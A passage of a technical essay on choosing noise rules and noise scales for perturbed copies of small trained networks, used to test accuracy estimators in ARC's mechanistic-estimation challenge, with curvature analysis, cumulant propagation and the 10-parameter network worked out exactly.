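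Sharpness has another limitation for this purpose. Average-case sharpness measures how much the loss rises on average, while a test of an estimator needs copies that differ from one another. The difference depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. For small equal noise around a minimum, the mean rise in loss is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum h_k$, and the spread between copies relative to this mean is:

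$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the rise}}{\text{mean rise}} = \frac{\sqrt{2\sum h_k^2}}{\sum h_k}$$

If all 432 directions are equally curved, this ratio is 7%, and every copy gets worse by about the same amount. If five equally curved directions account for nearly all the curvature, the ratio is 63%.

*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) proposes a measure of how unevenly the curvature is distributed within a layer, for predicting performance on new data. The order-2 version of this measure, *R*, is the logarithm of $\sum h_k^2 / (\sum h_k)^2$. When noise is added to one layer alone, the ratio above is $\sqrt{2e^R}$, with *R* computed for that layer. *R* could thus help a tester find layers where noise makes the copies differ, at least in their loss.

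### Scaling the noise to the weights

The usual answer to the rescaling objection is to scale the noise to the size of the weights. The table compares equal noise with three rules that do this. The root mean square of a group of weights measures their typical size and is the square root of their average squared value.

| Rule | Noise scale of a weight | Same family after rescaling one neuron? | Same family after rescaling a whole layer by one constant? | Changes zero weights? |
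|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | σ | No | No | Yes |
| Magnitude-aware | σ × the size of the weight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Layer-scaled | σ × the root mean square of its matrix | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron-scaled | σ × the root mean square of its neuron's incoming weights in that matrix | Not in general | Yes | Yes, unless all those weights are zero |

Magnitude-aware noise turns a weight *w* into *w*(1 + σ*z*). If rescaling has multiplied the weight by *k*, the noisy weight becomes *kw*(1 + σ*z*), exactly *k* times what it was before. The same draws of *z* therefore produce the same function whether we start from the original parent or the rescaled one. Kwon and colleagues applied this idea to sharpness in 2021 and called the result adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that both average-case and worst-case adaptive sharpness stay the same under any multiplication of the weights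 that leaves the network's function unchanged.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason for using magnitude-aware noise, which is that equal noise makes many weights switch signs. With σ = 0.1, equal noise switches the sign of a weight of 0.05 in 31% of copies, but almost never that of a weight of 1. Under magnitude-aware noise, every weight has the same chance of switching signs. This chance is negligible at σ = 0.1 and 2.3% at σ = 0.5, or about ten of the 432 weights in each copy.

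The signs of the smallest weights can affect a network's accuracy. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) added noise of equal strength to all the weights of small image classifiers, then replaced each weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. A moderate amount of noise made these simplified networks more accurate, and so did reversing the signs of only the smallest weights. However, the replacement makes the smallest weights as strong as the largest. In an ordinary network, changing a weight from 0.01 to −0.01 may have hardly any effect.

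The main weakness of magnitude-aware noise is that it can make a test too easy, because it leaves zero weights at zero and barely changes weights close to zero. ARC's partial explanation of $M_{16,10}$ relies on two neurons that receive almost no input from the other fourteen. If one of those near-zero weights is 0.01, magnitude-aware noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes it by 0.001, so the two neurons stay isolated in every copy. Equal noise with the same σ gives each of them fourteen stray connections with a typical size of 0.1. An estimator that ignores the connections from the other fourteen neurons can pass a test with magnitude-aware noise, but it has to account for them when the noise is equal.

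Jiang and colleagues give every weight a little noise by setting the variance to σ²*w*² + 0.001². With σ = 0.1, the added term dominates for weights smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. Because that term is fixed, the amount of noise relative to these weights again depends on how the neurons are scaled.

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness does not correct for the scale of the logits. Multiplying the whole output matrix $W^{oh}$ by ten makes every logit ten times as large, which changes the loss and therefore the sharpness. One remedy is to divide the logits by their standard deviation before calculating the loss. Estimating accuracy does not require this step, because the multiplication does not change which logit is highest. With magnitude-aware or layer-scaled noise, every perturbed copy also keeps the accuracy it would have had without the multiplication.

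Layer-scaled noise changes zero weights and scales with the overall size of each matrix, so each of the three matrices in ARC's recurrent networks gets its own noise scale. If we rescale all the hidden neurons by the same constant, the noise on $W^{hi}$ and $W^{oh}$ changes in proportion and the noise on $W^{hh}$ doesn't change. Rescaling only one neuron changes the typical size of a matrix but not every weight in it, so the family of perturbed copies changes too.

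Filter normalisation, a method for plotting loss landscapes, scales noise by neuron. It draws a random direction and rescales each neuron's part of it (each filter's part, in an image network) to the length of that neuron's own weights. This works well with batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's output, because scaling a neuron's incoming weights then doesn't change the network's function. Without batch normalisation, rescaling one neuron also changes one incoming weight of each neuron it feeds into, which changes the noise on all of that neuron's other incoming weights. Jiang and colleagues merged the batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights before measuring sharpness, so that hidden changes of scale could not distort the results.

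Transformers have a further symmetry that favours layer-scaled noise over magnitude-aware noise. Their attention layers compare parts of the input using a query matrix and a key matrix, and only the product of the two affects the comparison. Rotating both matrices in the same way leaves this product unchanged. Gaussian noise of equal size throughout a matrix has the same distribution after a rotation, so equal and layer-scaled noise each produce the same family of perturbed networks whether or not the matrices are rotated first. Magnitude-aware noise produces a different family after a rotation. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the pair of weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), and magnitude-aware noise changes only one weight in the original pair but both in the rotated pair.

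Sharpness research offers little help in choosing between these rules, because researchers have judged them by how well they predict performance on new data, which doesn't tell us which rule produces the best test of an estimator. The results are also mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained a main set of about 2,000 image classifiers and compared sharpness with the generalisation gap, the difference between errors on new data and on training data. Making worst-case sharpness magnitude-aware raised its rank correlation with the gap from 0.40 to 0.48. For random noise, the same change raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.37 overall but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.32 when they varied one training setting at a time. Andriushchenko and colleagues later found correlations near zero or negative between adaptive worst-case sharpness and test error among 56 larger image models.

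### Balancing the network first

A tester who wants noise on the zero weights and a family that doesn't depend on the scaling can put the parent into a standard form before adding noise. The Alignment Research Center's standard form for $M_{2,2}$, with input weights of +1 and −1, does not suit $M_{16,10}$. One of the two neurons in the nearly isolated circuit of $M_{16,10}$ has an input weight close to zero, and scaling that weight to 1 would mean multiplying it by a very large constant.

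A better standard form is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Leaving out the self-connection, let *A* be the sum of the squares of a neuron's incoming weights and *B* the sum for its outgoing weights. Rescaling the neuron by *k* changes their total to *k*²*A* + *B*/*k*², which is smallest when:

$$k = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/4}$$

The researcher applies this to each neuron in turn and repeats until the weights settle. If every neuron has a path from the input and a path to the output, every rescaled version of the network settles into the same balanced form. Adding layer-scaled noise to the balanced network then gives the same family whichever version the researcher started from. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, Bisla and colleagues balanced networks in a similar way before measuring sharpness, and adaptive sharpness makes this step unnecessary. For testing estimators,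 balancing has the advantage that the noise still reaches the zero weights.

### Noise that leaves the loss nearly unchanged

All the rules so far usually make the network worse. Loss-preserving noise instead moves the weights mainly in directions that have little effect on the loss. If *H* is the Hessian, the loss near a minimum rises by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, so a natural choice is Gaussian noise shaped by the inverse of the curvature:

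$$\delta \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ \sigma^2 (H + \tau I)^{-1}\right)$$

A direction with curvature *h* receives noise with variance σ²/(*h* + τ). Flat directions therefore get much more noise than sharp ones, and no direction adds more than σ²/2 to the loss on average. The small positive number τ keeps the noise finite where the curvature is zero.

Rescaling itself creates such directions. $M_{16,10}$ has sixteen hidden neurons, so there are at least sixteen ways to change its weights without changing the function. At an exact minimum of the loss, the curvature in all sixteen directions is zero, so the rule adds the most noise there. Small movements in these directions don't affect what the network computes, but larger ones can damage the network because the noise moves the weights in a straight line, while the rescaled versions of the network lie on a curve. Balancing the network doesn't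 remove these directions, so the tester should exclude them from the noise.

The Hessian of a 432-parameter network has about 187,000 entries and is easy to invert. The Hessian of a billion-parameter network would have 10^18 entries, so researchers would have to approximate it.

In a proof about performance on new data, Zhang and colleagues use a closely related distribution that draws weights uniformly from the region where $\delta^\top H \delta \le \rho^2$. Within the quadratic approximation, no draw raises the loss by more than ρ²/2. The average rise for *n* weights is

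$$\frac{n}{2(n+2)}\rho^2$$

which is 0.498ρ² when *n* = 432. Nearly all the copies are therefore close to the upper limit, and the standard deviation of the rise is less than 0.5% of its mean.

Another approach avoids the quadratic approximation by sampling weights directly, with a probability that falls as the loss rises:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right)$$

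Here $w^*$ is the parent, β sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and γ keeps the samples near the parent. Testers commonly draw the samples with a random walk that repeatedly takes a small step towards lower loss and adds a little noise. Successive positions are very similar, so a tester has to keep only widely spaced ones to get nearly independent copies. The distance term also treats all weights alike, so rescaling the parent changes the family.

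Researchers use this distribution to estimate the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how much room there is around a network's weights to move without raising the loss. Consider all the weight settings near the parent whose loss is within ε of the parent's. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region falls in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A lower λ means that more of the surrounding space has low loss. The estimate is the average rise in loss over the samples, multiplied by β:

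$$\hat{\lambda} = \beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

If all 432 directions are curved, λ is half the number of weights, or 216, and flat directions lower it. When β is large and γ has little influence, the standard deviation of the rise is 1/√λ times its mean, which is 7% for λ = 216 and 14% for λ = 50.

Loss-preserving copies are a poor test of whether an estimator can track changes in accuracy, because their accuracies are likely to fall in a narrow range, where a constant guess is hard to beat. Two copies with the same loss can still differ somewhat in accuracy, because the loss also depends on how far apart the logits are.

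These copies are better for finding false alarms, because an estimator that predicts very different accuracies for them is reacting to weight changes that hardly affect performance. The copies may differ more in their accuracy on one kind of input, such as inputs where the largest number comes last, because the rule keeps the average loss nearly constant but errors on one kind of input can still rise while errors on another fall.

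### Which rule suits which test

For ARC's challenge, the best default is probably layer-scaled noise on a balanced version of $M_{16,10}$. This noise doesn't depend on how the neurons were scaled, and it disturbs the near-zero weights that an explanation might ignore. Equal noise on the weights as ARC published them is simpler and easy to reproduce, but the tester should apply it before any rescaling.

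Magnitude-aware noise is suited to the narrower question of whether an estimator can handle changes in the strength of existing connections. It also reasonably models errors that grow with the size of a weight, such as floating-point rounding. If an estimator passes this test but fails with layer-scaled noise of similar strength, the first thing to check is how it treats small weights.

An advantage of layer-scaled noise in a transformer is that rotating the queries and keys doesn't affect it. Equal noise is a poor choice for comparing networks from different training seeds, since the same σ can be mild for one network and severe for another with larger weights.

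Rescaling can also test an estimator without noise or reference accuracies. The tester multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by a random positive constant, divides its outgoing weights by the same constant, and runs the estimator again. This doesn't change the network's accuracy, so the estimate should stay the same. The linear prediction fails this test unless it balances the weights first, because its slopes apply to only one scaling of the parent.

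## Choosing how much noise to add

The noise scale σ has to lie between two limits. If it is too small, every noisy copy has nearly the parent's accuracy, and a constant guess beats sampling at most budgets. If it is too large, the noise overwhelms the weights that training produced, and the test has little to do with the trained network. Both limits vary between networks, so the tester has to measure them.

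### Sweeping the noise scale

The tester first fixes the noise rule, then tries about a dozen values of σ. With layer-scaled noise, twelve values from 0.003 to 10, each about double the last, should cover the range from negligible noise to noise that destroys the network's accuracy. At each value, the tester draws 200 copies, measures their accuracies, and plots the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* against σ. Reusing the same 200 random draws at every σ makes the curves smoother, because each copy moves away from the parent along a straight line as σ grows, but the final test should use fresh draws.

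For $M_{16,10}$, measuring every copy on 100,000 inputs takes about 1.4 × 10^12 operations for the whole sweep, roughly as many as computing the reference accuracies for one final test. Measuring accuracy on *R* inputs also adds *m*(1 − *m*)/*R* to the variance between copies, which the tester should subtract before looking for the lower limit. At an accuracy of 95%, this added variance creates an apparent spread of 0.07 percentage points with 100,000 inputs and 0.22 points with 10,000.

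That limit depends on the budget. Rearranging the crossing-point formula for the constant guess gives the spread at which sampling *N* inputs is exactly as accurate as the guess:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N+1}}$$

For copies that average 95% accuracy, the standard error from sampling is 2.2 points with 100 inputs, 0.7 points with 1,000 and 0.2 points with 10,000. A test with a larger budget can therefore use milder noise. If a linear prediction from the noise explains 90% of the variance in accuracy between copies, their accuracies need a spread of 2.2 points at 1,000 inputs, instead of 0.7, for sampling to have as small an error as the prediction.

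The upper limit is harder to read off the plot. The spread starts near zero, grows with σ, and shrinks again once most copies are close to chance (10% for $M_{16,10}$). The same spread can occur at two very different noise scales, so the tester has to check the mean too.

A histogram of the accuracies is also worth plotting, because it shows whether the copies split into two groups. If half the copies score about 95% and the other half about 15%, the standard deviation is about 40 points, and a method that can only recognise a broken copy will look excellent. It seems safer to stay below the σ at which this split appears. Even then, a copy can keep its accuracy while computing its answers differently, so an upper limit based on accuracy is provisional.

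### What curvature predicts

The curvature of the loss, given by the Hessian *H*, predicts the left-hand end of the plot. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so adding equal noise σ*z* to the weights raises the loss by approximately

$$L(w+\sigma z) - L(w) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, z^\top H z = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i h_i z_i^2$$

The $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of *H*, and the $z_i$ in the sum are the components of the noise along its eigenvectors. These components are still independent standard normal variables, because rotating equal Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution. The square of a standard normal variable has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, which gives:

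$$\text{mean rise} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H), \qquad \text{variance of the rise} = \frac{\sigma^4}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread:

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,H)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(H^2)}$$

The number *k* is an effective count of the curved directions. It equals the number of curved directions when they are all equally curved and the rest are flat, and it is close to 1 when one direction is far more curved than all the others. With *k* = 200, the relative spread is 10%, so the copies are almost equally damaged.

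The noise scale cancels out of this ratio, so while the approximation holds, adding more noise doesn't increase the variation between copies relative to the average damage. As a rough guide, suppose that accuracy falls in proportion to the rise in loss. With *k* = 200, a spread of 3 points requires an average drop of 30 points, which would take $M_{16,10}$ from 95% to 65%. With *k* = 5, an average drop of 4.7 points is enough.

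For a 432-parameter network, the tester can easily compute *k* from the full Hessian. For a large network, the tester can draw random vectors *v* whose entries are +1 or −1. The average of $v^\top H v$ is tr(*H*), and the average squared length of *Hv* is tr(*H*²). Software can calculate *Hv* without building *H*, using about as much compute as a few steps of training.

### Where the approximation fails

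The derivation assumes that the parent is at a minimum of the loss. ARC penalizes large weights, so its networks can at best be at a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, where the loss alone still has a nonzero gradient *g*. This gradient adds σ²‖*g*‖² to the variance between copies, which dominates when the noise is very small because the curvature term shrinks as σ⁴. Training may also stop at a point where some directions curve downwards. Negative eigenvalues then cancel positive ones in tr(*H*) but not in tr(*H*²), so *k* is no longer a useful count.

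Large noise makes the higher-order terms matter. In a recurrent network they may matter even at a relatively small σ, because the same matrix acts at every step. With ten inputs, the first one passes through $W^{hh}$ nine times. If noise strengthens its path by 10% at each step, the total effect is a factor of 1.1^9, or about 2.4. While the approximation holds, doubling σ quadruples the mean rise in loss, so the sweep shows the approximation failing where the results depart from that pattern.

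Accuracy needs separate treatment. On a fixed set of test inputs, it changes in jumps as single answers flip, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere and a Hessian of the measured accuracy would be useless. Averaging over all Gaussian inputs normally smooths out the jumps, but the slopes need not be zero, because the parent may not be at a peak of accuracy. Let *g* and *A* now be the slopes and second derivatives of this smooth accuracy. Then:

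$$s^2 \approx \sigma^2\|g\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^4}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2)$$

The linear prediction captures the first term and misses the second, so the share of the variance that it explains is

$$R^2 \approx \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2)}$$

This share falls as the noise grows. If it is 0.9 at one noise scale, it is 0.69 at twice that scale and 0.5 at three times. The prediction's mean squared error grows 16-fold each time σ doubles. If a network has a usable range of σ, it is therefore better to choose a value near the top, where a simple regression is a weaker baseline.

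The curvature formulas also don't predict the level at which accuracy stops falling. Accuracy levels off near chance, while loss can keep rising as wrong answers become more confident.

### Mixing noise scales

Drawing a different σ for each copy gives more variety. If σ is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum, and the loss rises as the curvature formulas predict, then with *k* = 200 the relative spread of the rise in loss increases from 10% to about 90%.

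But almost all of the extra spread comes from the size of the noise, σ, which accounts for about 98% of the variance in this example. An estimator can therefore explain nearly all of the variance by measuring σ and looking up the average damage on a curve. If the estimator has the parent's weights as advice, it can typically measure σ to within about 3% by taking the root mean square difference between those weights and the copy's 432 weights. Without them, it could still guess σ from the typical size of the copy's weights, which grows with the noise.

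Testing at several noise scales is still a good idea if the tester scores each scale as a separate family, with its own constant guess as the baseline. If a single combined score is necessary, the baseline should be a guess that depends on the noise scale σ, fitted across all the scales tested.

Another way to increase the spread is to confine the noise to a few fixed directions in the space of weights. With five directions, *k* is at most 5 when the trained weights are at a minimum, so the relative spread is at least 63%. But this also makes regression more effective, because a full quadratic formula in five variables has only 21 coefficients, and a few hundred measured copies would be enough to estimate them. Adding noise to all the weights gives less spread but makes it much harder for a short formula to imitate an explanation.

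### Calibrating by tolerated damage

A fixed σ can be harmless to one network and ruinous to another. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of generalisation by fixing the damage and solving for the noise scale. For each image classifier, they used the largest σ at which the noisy copies still had an average training error of at most 10%:

$$\sigma^* = \max\left\{\sigma : \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\hat{L}(w+u)\right] \le 0.1\right\}$$

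Here $\hat{L}$ is the share of training images that the network gets wrong. They found σ* by repeatedly halving an interval. At each step, the program tests the midpoint, averaging the accuracy over several draws of noise, and keeps the lower half if the damage is too great and the upper half otherwise. This works only if damage increases steadily with σ, which they report was true of almost all their networks.

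The program targets a drop of 10 percentage points from the network's own accuracy instead of an error of 10%. Nearly all of their classifiers had a training accuracy above 99%, so the two rules gave almost the same σ. For $M_{16,10}$, however, the target average accuracy is 85.3% under the program's rule and 90% under the other. The drop is the better rule for comparing networks because a network that already gets 12% of inputs wrong could never meet a 10% error target.

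Neither rule controls *s*, the spread in accuracy across copies, so a tester who calibrates by average damage still has to check it. If accuracy followed the curvature formulas, copies of $M_{16,10}$ averaging 90% accuracy would have a spread of only about half a point at *k* = 200. Guessing the same accuracy for every copy would then be about as good as estimating each copy's accuracy from 3,200 sampled inputs. At *k* = 5, the spread would be 3.4 points, and the constant guess would be only as good as sampling about 79 inputs.

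Because Jiang and colleagues chose σ after training, from fewer than 20,000 possible values, they had to add a penalty of 10 to the bound they were proving (the natural logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9). The same caution applies to testing estimators, because someone who tries many noise scales and reports the one that makes a method look best has fitted the test to the method. The tester should choose σ based on the copies' accuracies, before seeing any of the estimator's errors.

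Their results are about whether a network that tolerates more noise also does better on new data, which is a different question. Used alone, 1/σ* had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the generalisation gap, where 1 would mean it ordered every pair of networks correctly. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gap plus random errors of about 2 percentage points gave 0.71. The correlation was 0.76 when only the learning rate varied, but close to zero when only the width or the amount of dropout (switching off random neurons during training) varied. The correlation also depended on how long the networks trained. For the worst-case version of the measure, it was 0.40 among networks trained to a loss of 0.01 and 0.30 among those stopped at 0.1.

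None of this is a reason to avoid using the calibration to set σ, because setting σ requires only that more noise does more damage to the one network under test. Predicting generalisation requires comparing networks, and that comparison may fail for many reasons.

The size of the noise also affects which of two networks looks sharper. While σ is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, sharpness is proportional to σ² in every network, so the order stays the same. At larger scales the order can reverse. Suppose the loss of network A rises by σ² and that of network B by 0.5σ² + 10σ⁴. At σ = 0.1, A's loss rises by 0.010 and B's by 0.006, but at σ = 0.3, A's rises by 0.090 and B's by 0.126. Measuring sharpness at several noise scales is therefore more reliable than extrapolating from one.

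### When noise replaces the trained weights

In a layered ReLU network without biases, multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the logits by the same constant and leaves every answer unchanged, so only the ratio of noise to trained weights matters. As layer-scaled noise grows, the parent's weights become a small correction to a random Gaussian matrix, and in the limit the copy gives the same answers as an untrained network.

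| σ, relative to the typical weight in the matrix | Share of the copy's squared weights due to noise | Chance that a weight of typical size changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 90% | 37% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% |

The effect compounds with depth. If each layer passed on the trained and random parts of its input in these proportions, then with σ = 0.5 the purely trained part of the signal would fall to 0.8^8, or 17%, after eight layers. The actual loss may be smaller if training has strengthened the important directions, which is another reason to measure the damage.

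Heavy noise also makes it possible to use methods for random networks on the copies. One such method is cumulant propagation, which ARC's researchers use in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

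The method starts with the cumulants of the random input, which are known exactly, and updates them layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix transforms them by a simple, exact rule. ReLU is harder to handle, so the method replaces it with a truncated series of polynomials chosen to fit well when the input is Gaussian. The final means are the estimate. The user chooses *K*, the highest order of cumulant to track. A higher *K* is more accurate in a wide network but takes much more computation, because the number of cumulants grows as the width to the power *K*.

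A direct implementation doesn't work well. The covariance between two different neurons is usually small in a wide network, so a truncated series approximates it accurately. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither does the error from truncating its series. ARC's researchers therefore use a separate calculation for cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

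With both corrections, they proved that for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the basic method matches sampling up to constant factors. A version that stores the higher-order cumulants in compressed form outperforms sampling by a factor proportional to the width, once the required precision is high enough. They also tested ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the compressed version was around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four, 10 to 100 times. With eight layers, it began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

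The advantage is largest for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output neuron would exceed a threshold, giving sampling and the third-order method similar amounts of computing, enough for 5,695 random inputs. For events 100 times too rare for that many samples to be useful, the third-order method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. It was more accurate than every baseline until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare.

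*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* conjectures that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *n* is the width. Deep or narrow networks are therefore difficult, and tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse when the width is small. No one yet knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or at very high precision in a network of fixed width.

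Trained networks are a further problem. The researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the small network's weights are no longer random after some training. They propose treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. A noisy copy has this form by construction, with the parent's weights as the structured part and the added noise as the random part. At high noise the random part dominates, so the unsolved problem of handling the structured part no longer matters.

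Mechanistic methods have also done well on other random objects. Hilton and colleagues report estimators that beat sampling by a logarithmic factor when estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the value of a calculation on random tensors (arrays with any number of dimensions).

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's contest on random networks gives an independent check on these results. The organisers changed the networks' shape twice, which altered the ratio of depth to width and therefore how hard the problem should be for cumulant propagation.

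| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

The leading entries in the warm-up round appear to have combined third-order cumulant propagation with small learned networks. Phase 1 had four times as many layers, which would have made the third-order method's relative error 64 times as large if the conjectured formula describes the actual error and not just its upper limit. AIcrowd reports that the best methods in that phase "tended to be based on variations of sampling". *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the approaches contestants described on the forum, lists cumulant methods as "closed as a competitor" at 32 layers.

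AIcrowd explains that the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance, though they expected 16 layers to remain a challenge. By the same formula, the third-order method's relative error should have fallen 512-fold from Phase 1. At least one contestant built on that method in Phase 2. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November, but no final ranking appears to be public as of early December. According to AIcrowd, the organisers plan to publish a report that compares the entries with the baselines and classifies them by method.

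The contest has therefore not yet settled whether mechanistic methods are best for random networks of this size. Sampling was hard to beat on deep networks in Phase 1, so random networks are not necessarily easy. But a wide, shallow trained network that has received too much noise falls in the range where cumulant propagation is known to work.

### Setting the upper limit with a control

ARC's theorems don't cover $M_{16,10}$, because they assume a wide network with independent weights in each layer. $M_{16,10}$ has only sixteen hidden neurons and uses the same recurrent matrix at every step. Extreme noise still makes its accuracy easy to estimate, but for a different reason.

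As the noise on $W^{hh}$ grows, each step multiplies the hidden state by a larger factor. The first number in the sequence is multiplied the most times, so its effect on the hidden state eventually becomes much larger than that of the other numbers. Because ReLU preserves positive scaling, the size of the first number then has no effect on the answer. Except in rare copies where every hidden neuron falls to zero, the network gives one answer whenever the first number is positive and one, possibly the same, whenever it is negative.

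An estimator can find both answers with two runs of the copy, using sequences that start with 1 or −1 and continue with zeros. The symmetry of the input distribution then gives the accuracy:

- If the answer is "first position" only when the first number is positive, the accuracy is 15.4%.
- If the answer is "first position" only when the first number is negative, the accuracy is 4.6%.
- In all other cases, the accuracy is exactly 10%.

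At extreme noise, this two-run estimator is almost exact, while sampling would need thousands of runs to get within half a percentage point. Accuracy also differs between copies, so a constant guess is less accurate than the estimator. The estimator would satisfy a naive version of ARC's challenge without using anything the network learned about finding the second-largest number.

The tester can set the upper limit by also running a control at every σ in the sweep. The control is an estimator designed for networks with no trained structure, which can be the two-run estimator for $M_{16,10}$ or cumulant propagation for a wide layered network. If the control fails at low noise but starts to match sampling at some larger σ, the test should stay well below that σ, because a good score above it is no evidence that a method can handle anything the parent learned. If the control does well even at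 low noise, it should be included as a baseline that a new method has to beat.

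## Checking that noisy copies still compute in the same way

A noisy copy can keep most of its parent's accuracy and still reach its answers differently. If an estimator that relies on a particular circuit in the parent fails on such a copy, the explanation of the parent may have been wrong, or the noise may have broken the circuit. Sometimes outputs alone give no information about whether the circuit survived. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a chain without feedback that respond to their input in exactly the same way after two steps. Setting the input and reading the output at that point can't distinguish the two, however many trials are run, but recording a single unit in the middle distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

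There are four main signs that a copy still works like its parent:

- The copy's weights meet the conditions that the explanation of the parent relies on.
- Its output responds in the same way when someone changes the activations of particular neurons.
- It ignores the same changes to the input.
- The loss has no barrier, or hump, on the straight line between the parent's weights and the copy's.

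These can disagree, and ARC's 10-parameter network is simple enough to work out exactly how.

### The 10-parameter network in full

$M_{2,2}$ has only two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the second largest is simply the smaller one. Once the Alignment Research Center has rescaled the input weights to +1 and −1, the other hidden weights have the form

$$W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -a_1 & b_1 \\ b_2 & -a_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 < a_1, a_2 \le 1, \qquad b_1, b_2 \ge 1$$

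These inequalities are ARC's conditions on the signs and sizes of the hidden weights. ARC also requires each neuron's output weights to favour one answer and count against the other. Neuron 1 favours "first position" with total strength *u*, and neuron 2 favours "second position" with total strength *v*.

If $x_0$ is positive, the final activations of the two neurons are

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - a_1 x_0), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_2 x_0 - x_1)$$

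and if $x_0$ is negative, they are

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - b_1 x_0), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 x_0 - x_1)$$

The network answers "second position" when $\Delta = v y_2 - u y_1$ is positive and "first position" when it is negative. The answer is therefore right whenever Δ has the same sign as $x_0 - x_1$. This divides the plane of inputs into six regions:

| $x_0$ | Region | Active neurons | Δ |
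|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $x_1 < a_1 x_0$ | 2 | $v(b_2 x_0 - x_1)$ |
| Positive | $a_1 x_0 < x_1 < b_2 x_0$ | Both | $(u a_1 + v b_2)x_0 - (u+v)x_1$ |
| Positive | $x_1 > b_2 x_0$ | 1 | $u(a_1 x_0 - x_1)$ |
| Negative | $x_1 > a_2 x_0$ | 1 | $u(b_1 x_0 - x_1)$ |
| Negative | $b_1 x_0 < x_1 < a_2 x_0$ | Both | $(u b_1 + v a_2)x_0 - (u+v)x_1$ |
| Negative | $x_1 < b_1 x_0$ | 2 | $v(a_2 x_0 - x_1)$ |

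In the four regions with one active neuron, the size conditions guarantee the right answer. The line $x_0 = x_1$, where the right answer changes, runs through the two regions where both neurons are active. The network is always right in those two regions only if the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ are equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048.

Suppose the coefficients differ by a fraction *t* in both regions. The network then switches answers at $x_1 = (1+t)x_0$ instead of at $x_1 = x_0$. Near 45 degrees, changing a line's slope by *t* turns it by *t*/2 radians, so the two wedges of wrong answers together cover *t* radians. Gaussian inputs are spread evenly over all directions, a full circle of 2π radians, which gives

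$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{t}{2\pi}$$

This is about 1 in 13,000 at *t* = 1/2048, 0.16% at *t* = 1% and 1.6% at *t* = 10%.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 22 for the two near-equalities, and 4 for comparing the coefficients in the four outer regions. The table shows that these comparisons follow from the size conditions, so 36 bits may be enough. In a copy with *t* = 1%, the near-equalities account for only about 13 bits. Mild noise therefore weakens the near-equalities first and leaves the signs and sizes intact, unless the trained weights lie right at the edge of their allowed ranges.

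### A perfect network at the edge of its ranges

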